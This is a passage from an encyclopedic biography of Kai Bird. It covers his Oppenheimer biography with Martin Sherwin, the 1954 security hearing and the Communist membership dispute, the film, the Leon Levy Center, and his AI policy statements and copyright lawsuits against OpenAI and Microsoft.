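Sherwin (1937–2021) had written one book, on American atomic strategy in the Second World War, when he signed a $70,000 contract with Knopf on March 13, 1980, for a life of J. Robert Oppenheimer. He expected to finish in five years. Kifer's *Behind ‘Oppenheimer,’ a prizewinning biography 25 years in the making* reports that he instead collected about 50,000 pages of interviews, letters, diaries, declassified papers and FBI files, which he stored in boxes in his basement, attic and office. Oppenheimer's son, Peter, refused a formal interview, so Sherwin rode a horse to the family's cabin in New Mexico and talked to him while they built a fence.

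Counts of Sherwin's interviews range from 112 to more than 200, and Bird has given different figures. Sherwin's early start mattered more than the number, because it let him interview people like Haakon Chevalier, once Oppenheimer's closest friend at Berkeley, whom he questioned in 1982, three years before Chevalier died. But by the late 1990s Sherwin had written almost nothing, and he joked that he would take the book to his grave.

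In 1999 Sherwin asked Bird to join him. Bird was 48, had no doctorate and could not find a newspaper job. He refused at first because of the friendship he had lost over *The Chairman*, and Sherwin spent months winning over both Bird and Goldmark. In 2000 Knopf agreed to pay a further $290,000. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Oppenheimer’s big-screen odyssey* (2023), Sherwin gave Bird the larger share because Bird would have no other income.

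Bird told Van Leuven, in *Prometheus Unbound*, that Sherwin did 95 percent of the research. Bird began with the chapters on Oppenheimer's childhood, which prompted Sherwin to start writing too, and they sent chapters back and forth for four or five years. Bird also did some research, and found Anne Wilson, Oppenheimer's last secretary at Los Alamos, who remembered him muttering "those poor little people" on the way to work soon after the first atomic test in July 1945. When Bird repeated this to Sherwin, Sherwin noticed that in the same week Oppenheimer had been telling the bomber crews the height at which the bomb would do the most damage.

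### From Los Alamos to the 1954 security hearing

Oppenheimer (1904–1967) was a theoretical physicist at Berkeley who had never run anything larger than a group of graduate students. In 1942 General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, chose him to direct the laboratory at Los Alamos that would build the atomic bomb. Bird says Oppenheimer led by standing at the back while chemists, engineers and physicists argued, then coming forward to sum up in a way that pointed to the next step. When some of his scientists asked in the spring of 1945 why they should continue now that Germany had lost, he told them the bomb might end all war. He opposed a harmless demonstration of the bomb because he thought people would understand it only if it was used in combat.

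Within three months of Hiroshima, Oppenheimer warned a Philadelphia audience that the bomb was a weapon for aggressors and that any country could afford to build it. He became chairman of the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons. In 1949 he opposed a crash program to develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, but Truman ordered one. Bird and Sherwin also cover episodes that reflect badly on him. The American Institute of Physics cites their account of his secret testimony to Congress in 1949 against Bernard Peters, a former student whom the Nazis had held at Dachau.

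In the 1954 security hearing, the Atomic Energy Commission ended Oppenheimer's access to nuclear secrets. Bird and Sherwin argue that it did so because of his advice on weapons and used his left-wing past as a pretext. They note that the government already knew about this past. Groves had read Oppenheimer's FBI file before hiring him, and the commission reviewed the same history in 1947 and cleared him again. By 1953, however, Oppenheimer's public position had changed. That year he attacked reliance on nuclear weapons in *Foreign Affairs*, just as the Eisenhower administration was making them the basis of its defense policy. He had also ridiculed Lewis Strauss, the commission's new chairman, before a congressional committee. In December Strauss confronted him with a list of charges, including one about the hydrogen bomb.

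By the time of the hearing, Oppenheimer was only a consultant on a contract that would soon expire, and the commission could simply have stopped consulting him. Instead it chose a proceeding whose abuses Bird (2023) lists in *Oppenheimer, Nullified and Vindicated*, published in *The New Yorker*. The government illegally tapped Oppenheimer's home and his lawyer's office. The three-man board could read thousands of pages of FBI files, but the lawyer had no clearance and could not see the material being used against his client. Bird concludes that the purpose was to destroy Oppenheimer's authority, or, in the words of the physicist Edward Teller, to have him "defrocked in his own church".

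The commission gave other reasons. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against him, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The commissioners upheld the result four to one because of his character and associations, leaving the hydrogen bomb out of their decision. The most serious matter was the Chevalier affair. In the winter of 1942–43, Chevalier told Oppenheimer that a chemist named George Eltenton could pass scientific information to the Soviet consulate. Oppenheimer refused, but he took about six months to report the approach, told army investigators a partly invented story, and named Chevalier only when Groves ordered him to. In a 1954 essay in Partisan Review, Diana Trilling found this charge particularly damaging but argued for trusting him.

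Groves had known about the affair since 1943 and had kept Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, so the affair does not explain why the commission acted ten years later. The quarrel over weapons is a better explanation, and the board's own remarks on the hydrogen bomb support Bird and Sherwin's view. But Strauss could hardly have won on policy alone, and Oppenheimer's false statements gave him a case that many fair-minded people took seriously.

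Bird's wider claim about the hearing is harder to accept. He said on WNYC Studios' *Adapting Oppenheimer’s Life Story to Film, with Biographer Kai Bird* that several generations of scientists learned from it not to become public intellectuals who argue about policy before a general audience, and he applied the point to artificial intelligence. Yet within four years of the hearing, the chemist Linus Pauling had collected signatures from thousands of scientists against nuclear testing, and he later won the Nobel Peace Prize. The hearing did largely end Oppenheimer's own part in the public debate.

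### Was Oppenheimer a Communist?

Bird and Sherwin's most disputed finding is that Oppenheimer never joined the Communist Party. Bird describes him as "pink but not Red", a man who gave money to causes the party supported and whose brother, wife and closest friends had been members, but who never accepted party discipline. They rely on his repeated denials, some of them under oath, and on the FBI's failure over many years to find a party card or a record of dues. They called any attempt to label him a member "a futile exercise", a line Maslin (2005) quotes in *The Physics, Philosophy and, Literally, Dirty Laundry of Robert Oppenheimer*.

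The historians Gregg Herken, Harvey Klehr, John Earl Haynes and Barton Bernstein believe that Oppenheimer belonged to a secret party unit for Berkeley professors until about early 1942. Sherwin had heard some of the evidence for this from Chevalier in 1982. In the transcript of their conversation, the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Haakon Chevalier’s Interview*, Chevalier says that he and Oppenheimer were in a "closed unit" that kept no records, so one could call Oppenheimer a member or not. He was sure that Oppenheimer wrote two reports issued in 1940 in the name of the party's College Faculties Committee, though he judged largely by their style. Chevalier had been more definite in 1964. In a letter of July 23, reproduced by Herken (2023) in *Was Oppenheimer a Communist?*, he told Oppenheimer that his memoirs would reveal their membership. Oppenheimer threatened to sue,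 and in the published book Chevalier called the unit a discussion group.

Gordon Griffiths, a graduate student who was the party's liaison with the group from 1940 to 1942, is a better witness. His children offered his unpublished memoir to the Library of Congress in 2002, after his death. He remembered meeting twice a month at Chevalier's house or Oppenheimer's. He collected dues from Chevalier and another professor but not from Oppenheimer, because he understood that Oppenheimer contributed through a special channel. Griffiths wrote that he could not testify to Oppenheimer's membership if dues were the only test, but that all three men considered themselves Communists. Herken (2024), in *Robert Oppenheimer Was a Communist and a Patriot*, calls the memoir a "smoking gun". Herken had left the question open in his own book on Oppenheimer, published before he saw the memoir.

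Klehr and Haynes (2023) add wartime evidence. In December 1943 an FBI microphone picked up two local party officials speaking of Oppenheimer as a member who had become inactive. Bird and Sherwin answer that Communists assumed he was one of them because he behaved like one. A Soviet intelligence report of February 1944 also describes him as a secret member. The report is known from notes that Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, took in the agency's archive. Klehr and Haynes discussed it in a 2009 book, four years after *American Prometheus* came out.

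The same Soviet files record repeated failures to recruit Oppenheimer, so these historians do not think he was a spy. An account published by the Wilson Center uses another document, a letter to the Soviet security chief Lavrenty Beria, to argue that Oppenheimer did cooperate. In *J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Haynes and Klehr reject the claim that he knowingly helped Soviet espionage.

Some of the evidence for membership is weaker than the rest. Party officials may have repeated gossip, and Soviet officers may have got their information from them. Klehr and Haynes also say the physicist Philip Morrison credited Oppenheimer with a pamphlet defending the Soviet invasion of Finland. Herken, who interviewed Morrison and later found the pamphlet, dates it to a university ceremony in March 1939, eight months before the invasion.

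But Griffiths attended the meetings, sympathized with Oppenheimer and had nothing to gain. The lack of a party card proves little, because the party issued none to its secret members. Oppenheimer probably did belong to a party unit, whether or not he thought of himself as a member. Thomas Sakmyster, a historian of the party's underground, suggests that many people in such groups considered themselves only sympathizers.

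In autumn 2024, the four historians argued their case in the *Journal of Cold War Studies*, and The New York Times reported on the renewed dispute in *An Old Clash Heats Up Over Oppenheimer's Red Ties*. Bird declined the journal's invitation to respond, but he said that nothing had emerged since 2005 to confirm Oppenheimer's membership and that his critics were "pushing their own little crusade" because of the film. A blog post, *Soviet Document Calling Oppenheimer a Member of the CP* (2025), includes his reply in longer extracts from the Times article. The Soviet report did emerge after 2005, and Bird would have made a stronger case by explaining why he discounts it.

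If Oppenheimer was a member, he lied under oath in 1954. That would weaken the book's portrait of him more than its account of the hearing. Klehr and Haynes themselves say that Strauss stacked the hearing against him and that the country would have done better to keep Oppenheimer as a consultant.

### Reviews and prizes

Knopf published the 721-page book on April 5, 2005. Besides the 2006 Pulitzer, it won a National Book Critics Circle award and later the Duff Cooper Prize in Britain. Maslin praised its "lucid insight" and the way Bird and Sherwin connected Oppenheimer's childhood with his behavior on the witness stand, but she thought physics was clearly not its strength. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein had read a draft and told Bird and Sherwin, "your physics sucks". He then helped them correct it.

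Herken, later the leading critic of the book's account of party membership, gave it some of its warmest praise. His *Boston Globe* review, quoted in Faught's *Biography of the Bomb* (2023), compared it to Everest among books on Oppenheimer and the bomb. Thomas Julian was much less impressed in his review, objecting that Bird and Sherwin still believed Japan had wanted to surrender before Hiroshima, a point on which Bird and Frank also disagree.

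### Overturning the decision

After the Pulitzer, Sherwin suggested to Bird that they try to have the 1954 decision set aside. They wrote a 4,000-word memorandum on how the commission had broken its own rules, and the Washington law firm WilmerHale took the case without a fee. The firm withdrew three months later, after one of its partners, C. Boyden Gray, objected. His father, Gordon Gray, had chaired the board that ruled against Oppenheimer. Other lawyers advised that only an executive order, not the courts, could set the decision aside.

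Bird had an advantage in 2010 because President Obama's new White House counsel, Robert Bauer, was a friend from his high school in Cairo. Bauer was sympathetic, but two successive energy secretaries declined to act. The second, the physicist Ernest Moniz, said his lawyers had told him he could not restore Oppenheimer's clearance, and offered to name a student fellowship after Oppenheimer. Bird and Sherwin gave up when Donald Trump won the 2016 election.

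Tim Rieser, an aide to Senator Patrick Leahy whose father had worked at Los Alamos, revived the campaign under President Biden. He made two changes that proved important, addressing the appeal to Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm instead of the White House and making clear that canceling the decision would not posthumously restore Oppenheimer's clearance. Forty-three senators signed the appeal, including four Republicans.

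Bird made his own best contribution in March 2022, when he met Thom Mason, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory. Mason preferred an apology, but Bird persuaded him that only nullification would restore the integrity of the security system. Mason then got all eight surviving former directors of the laboratory to sign a letter of support.

Granholm vacated the decision on December 16, 2022, finding that the commission had violated its own procedures. Her staff reviewed the historical record, but she also read *American Prometheus*, so her order is not fully independent confirmation of the book. The order addressed the fairness of the hearing and did not settle whether Oppenheimer had been a Communist.

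### The film

Sherwin died of lung cancer on October 6, 2021, before the order and the film. Hollywood had held options on the book for most of the time since 2005. The director Sam Mendes commissioned a script that tried to cover Oppenheimer's whole life, but he found no studio for it. Bird and Sherwin sent the producers of another script a list of 108 historical falsehoods in it. J. David Wargo, a businessman who had studied physics and owned the option, flew to Los Angeles during the pandemic, and the book reached Christopher Nolan through Wargo's contacts there.

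Nolan wrote the screenplay before he met Bird in September 2021. Bird told him that any film should center on the loss of Oppenheimer's security clearance, which Nolan had already decided to do. Bird later read the script in a New York hotel and found that much of the dialogue came from the book. Nolan had added material from transcripts that Bird had never seen. Nolan also followed Bird and Sherwin's account of Oppenheimer's relationship with the Communist Party. Klehr and Haynes complain that the film repeats Oppenheimer's denials and leaves out most of the evidence against them.

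The film *Oppenheimer* opened on July 21, 2023, and won seven Academy Awards. It brought *American Prometheus* far more readers than the Pulitzer had. Knopf issued a new paperback to accompany the film, and the Leon Levy Center for Biography reports that the book then became an international bestseller, eighteen years after it first appeared. It reached number one on the *New York Times* list, according to Penguin Random House.

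## The Leon Levy Center, and his statements and lawsuits over AI

When the film *Oppenheimer* opened in 2023, Bird had been running the Leon Levy Center for Biography for more than six years. The center is part of the Graduate Center of the City University of New York (CUNY), in midtown Manhattan. It supports biographers, including those who, like Bird for most of his career, have no university post.

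### A center for biographers

Leon Levy (1925–2003) was a Wall Street investor who made much of his money in mutual funds. His estate funded the Leon Levy Foundation, which began work in 2004 with his widow, Shelby White, as founding trustee. In 2007 the foundation gave the Graduate Center the money to start the biography center, and it still pays for most of the center's work. It also supports archaeology, brain research, gardens, human rights and Jewish culture.

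In 2009 the historian David Nasaw, who helped found the center, called biography his profession's "unloved stepchild". Many of the best-known biographers were journalists or independent writers who lived on publishers' advances, and they had little contact with academics working on similar subjects. According to the center, its purpose is to bring the two groups together.

Bird succeeded Gary Giddins, a jazz and film critic and the biographer of Bing Crosby, as director. Earlier directors included Nancy Milford, who had written a bestselling life of Zelda Fitzgerald, and Brenda Wineapple, a literary biographer who had taught for many years.

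Bird took over the Leon Levy Center on January 27, 2017, while working on his book about Jimmy Carter. In the CUNY Graduate Center's announcement, its president, Chase Robinson, called Bird "the ideal ambassador in and out of the academy" for biography. Bird has published two books while running the Leon Levy Center, *The Outlier* and *American Scoundrel*.

The fellowships are the center's main work. Biographers compete for them each year, and the center announces the winners in the spring. The winners then spend an academic year in residence. Bird writes in *News Updates*, on his website, that there are currently five fellowships, each with a $72,000 grant. Fellows also get research assistance, a place to write and full use of the Graduate Center's research facilities.

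The grants total $360,000 a year. Each one funds about a year of a project that will probably take several, as most of Bird's own have. Bird himself held a Wilson Center fellowship while he and Sherwin were writing *American Prometheus*.

The center reserves one of its five fellowships for a biographer of a scientific figure. It funds this fellowship jointly with the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which supports research and the public understanding of science. A scientist's biographer has to learn the science as well as the life, which Bird had found hard with Oppenheimer.

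The program has changed somewhat since Bird arrived. When he was appointed, the center offered four fellowships for biographers and two for doctoral students writing dissertations. It has since added a fifth for biographers. Bird's current description of the program does not mention the dissertation fellowships, so the center may have dropped them. The science fellowship suits Bird's interests, but it is not clear how much he did to create it.

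The center has supported some substantial books:

- Elizabeth Kendall, a fellow in 2011–2012, wrote *Balanchine & the Lost Muse* (2013), about the choreographer George Balanchine's early years in Russia and the dancer Lidia Ivanova, who drowned in 1924.
- Heather Clark wrote *Red Comet* (2020), a life of Sylvia Plath of more than 1,000 pages that was a finalist for the Pulitzer Prize.
- Nicholas Boggs wrote *Baldwin: A Love Story* (2025), which follows James Baldwin through his relationships with four men.

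Kendall said that without the fellowship she "could never have written" her book. Her claim is plausible, because the subject required research in Russian sources and was unlikely to earn a large advance. It is hard to tell how many of the fellows' books depended on the center, since the center chose her remark for its own website and most fellows also have other grants and a publisher's advance.

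The center's public events include frequent talks, an annual fall lecture, and each spring either a conference or a "clinic" on the problems of writing biography. Biographers International Organization, a professional association, has held several of its annual conferences at the Graduate Center since 2018. The center also offers courses there, and during Bird's tenure the Graduate Center started a master's program in biography and memoir. Thad Ziolkowski, a poet and memoirist, is the deputy director. The advisory board includes Robert Caro, Hermione Lee, Stacy Schiff and Simon Winchester. Schiff and Winchester joined Bird in suing OpenAI.

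### What Bird has said about AI

Bird's public statements on AI date from July 2023, when he was giving many interviews about the film. On July 17 he published an essay in the New York Times (Carleton College's *Kai Bird ’73 publishes New York Times guest essay*, 2023). The Oman Observer also ran the full text as *The tragedy of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2023). Bird argues that the 1954 security hearing taught scientists to stay out of politics. As a result, he believes, Americans distrust scientists and have not had an informed discussion of AI with the people who are developing it. He wanted politicians to listen more to "technology innovators like Sam Altman", the chief executive of OpenAI, and to the physicists Kip Thorne and Michio Kaku.

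Three days later Bird made much the same case on the television program *Amanpour and Company*. The interviewer, Walter Isaacson, asked him whether Oppenheimer's story had any bearing on AI (PBS transcript, *Kai Bird on the Triumph and Tragedy of Robert Oppenheimer*, 2023). Bird answered that society was "drenched in science and technology" but had few scientists who could explain the policy choices in plain English. He added that if Oppenheimer were alive, he would want people to understand what AI would do to society and to regulate it.

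This last point about Oppenheimer is a guess, but a reasonable one. After the war he wanted an international authority with the power to inspect laboratories and factories everywhere, so that no country could secretly build an atomic bomb. Bird did not say what similar rules for AI would look like.

His claim about scientists fits the record after 1954 less well. Linus Pauling petitioned against nuclear testing, and other scientists also spoke out about nuclear weapons. In July 1955, a year after the commission ruled against Oppenheimer, Bertrand Russell published a manifesto against nuclear war that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. It led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament from 1957 onward. Hans Bethe, who had worked under Oppenheimer at Los Alamos and testified for him at the hearing, argued for a ban on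 nuclear tests and later against missile defenses. In the 1980s, the astronomer Carl Sagan warned on television and in magazines that a nuclear war could darken and cool the planet.

Other writers have drawn a more hopeful lesson from the same history. In The Atlantic, also in July 2023, John Mark Hansen pointed to the University of Chicago scientists who produced the first nuclear chain reaction and then worked to prevent the misuse of their discovery. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, a 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, also treats the Manhattan Project as evidence that scientists have considerable influence and a moral duty to use it.

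Even Oppenheimer continued to lecture publicly on science and culture, though he lost his influence on weapons policy. The American Scholar's *The Humanist in the Laboratory* notes that the government, which had taken away his clearance, secretly funded an organization that supported him in a public role as an anticommunist. A narrower version of Bird's claim, that the hearing frightened scientists who needed a security clearance for their work, is easier to defend. Pauling and Sagan did not depend on a clearance. It is hard to know how many others kept quiet, because people who decide not to speak seldom leave a record of it.

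Bird also wrote that the country spent the Cold War in a costly arms race because politicians silenced Oppenheimer. But the race was under way before Oppenheimer's hearing. Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, and the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, eight months before the hearing began.

Some AI scientists were already speaking out about its dangers when Bird was writing. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had left Google that May to talk freely about them. Later that month, hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman, signed a statement that compared the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Bird's list is odd, because Thorne and Kaku are physicists who do not work on AI, and Altman runs a company that sells it. Hinton would have been a better choice for a modern Oppenheimer, because he had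 both technical knowledge and some independence.

Bird's most specific position on AI was his support for a bill to forbid the use of federal money for any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts and three members of the House introduced the bill in April 2023, and Bird supported it that July in a statement reported by Politico. He said that humanity had missed its chance to prevent a nuclear arms race and should head off one in AI. The Scientific American opinion article *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger* gives the main reason for such a rule: faulty computerized warnings have nearly caused a nuclear war several times, and a person who can doubt the machine is a safeguard.

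Congress did not pass Markey's bill that session. The defense act of December 2024 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This policy is weaker than the funding ban Bird had supported.

Bird does not appear to have made further public statements about AI in 2025 or 2026. His name is on two lawsuits, but lawyers for a group of writers made the arguments in them.

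### Alter v. OpenAI

The journalist Julian Sancton filed the first suit, against OpenAI and Microsoft, in federal court in New York on November 21, 2023. Bird and ten other writers joined him on December 19, and the case was named after Jonathan Alter, who came first alphabetically. Bird and Alter had written together about Carter and the hostages earlier that year. The writers sued on behalf of a proposed class of at least tens of thousands of nonfiction authors. The Authors Guild, which was already suing the same companies with a group of novelists, supported them.

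The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that OpenAI infringed the authors' copyrights by copying their books without permission to train the models behind ChatGPT. A language model learns by predicting the next words in a text and adjusting itself when it is wrong. To train one this way on a large scale, a company first has to copy the text. The complaint also accuses Microsoft of making copies, and of contributing to OpenAI's infringement by supplying money and a specially built supercomputer. It quotes Altman's testimony to the Senate that "creators deserve control over how their creations are used".

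The complaint names three of Bird's books: *American Prometheus*, *The Good Spy* and *The Color of Truth*. The evidence that OpenAI used them was indirect in 2023, because the company kept its training data secret. OpenAI had disclosed that it trained GPT-3 partly on a collection called Books2. The three titles were in Books3, a set of pirated books that an independent developer had assembled to imitate OpenAI's data. The two collections were similar in size, and the lawyers inferred that their contents were similar too. They added that ChatGPT could summarize *The Good Spy* accurately, but that proves little, since a model could learn the outline of a widely reviewed book from its reviews.

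In April 2025 a federal judicial panel assigned this case and about a dozen others against OpenAI to one New York judge, Sidney Stein, for pretrial proceedings. *Generative AI*, a list of such cases by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes the merger and the joint complaint that the authors then filed. That October Stein allowed a claim that ChatGPT's answers themselves infringe copyright, relying on its output about George R. R. Martin's novels, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reports. The next day he refused to strike claims that OpenAI had infringed by downloading pirate libraries, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can’t Shake Download Claims in Books Copyright Suit* (2025).

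The companies' main defense is fair use. On September 4, 2026, Microsoft asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without trial when the material facts are not in real dispute. In its brief, Microsoft (2026) argues that training is "exceedingly transformative" because it turns books into a general tool for communication and learning, and that neither the training nor the products replace the books in the market. It also argues that the source of OpenAI's copies is incidental. OpenAI had already relied on fair use in the related case brought by the New York Times.

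Microsoft can point to two California decisions from 2025 that found training to be fair use. One also helps the authors, because the judge held that Anthropic, another AI company, could lawfully train on books but might still be liable for pirating them. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. Microsoft also cites the Supreme Court decision against *The Nation* that Bird has criticized. His criticism does not really conflict with his part in this suit, since the magazine printed only a short extract and the authors object to the copying of entire books.

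The claim that Microsoft contributed to OpenAI's infringement is less likely to succeed. In a separate filing, Microsoft (2026) argues that the Supreme Court's decision that year in *Cox v. Sony* ended liability for merely contributing materially to someone else's infringement. The 2023 complaint relied on that theory.

On October 24, 2026, the authors replied to Microsoft's motion for summary judgment in a heavily redacted brief that covers 194 books. PayAuthors' *Authors ask the court to deny Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarizes the brief. The authors' lawyers now rely more on a direct claim, that Microsoft passed copies of the books to OpenAI in exchange for something of value. They argue that handing over a complete, unchanged copy is not transformative, whatever OpenAI did with it afterwards. The shift to this claim is sensible, because it could survive both *Cox* and a finding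 that training is fair use. Stein had not ruled on fair use when the authors filed.

### Bird v. Microsoft

Bird, Alter, Jia Tolentino, Daniel Okrent and several others filed the second suit in the same New York court in June 2025, the day after the California ruling on Anthropic. This suit is against Microsoft, and OpenAI is not a defendant. According to Insurance Journal, the plaintiffs allege that Microsoft used a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books to train its own language model, Megatron. They also accuse Microsoft of downloading the pirated books. They want an order to stop the infringement and up to $150,000 for each work.

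News reports on the complaint do not list Bird's titles. The number of books matches Books3, a collection of about 197,000. If Books3 is the collection involved, it would include the three books named in the earlier suit.

Microsoft did not comment when the authors sued, and its fair use motion of September 2026 covers only the cases over OpenAI's models. On August 29, 2026, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026) still listed *Bird v. Microsoft* as a separate case, also before Stein. His ruling on the OpenAI cases will probably influence this one, since the question about training is nearly the same. But Microsoft could win on training and still face the claim that it downloaded the books illegally, the kind of claim Anthropic paid to settle.
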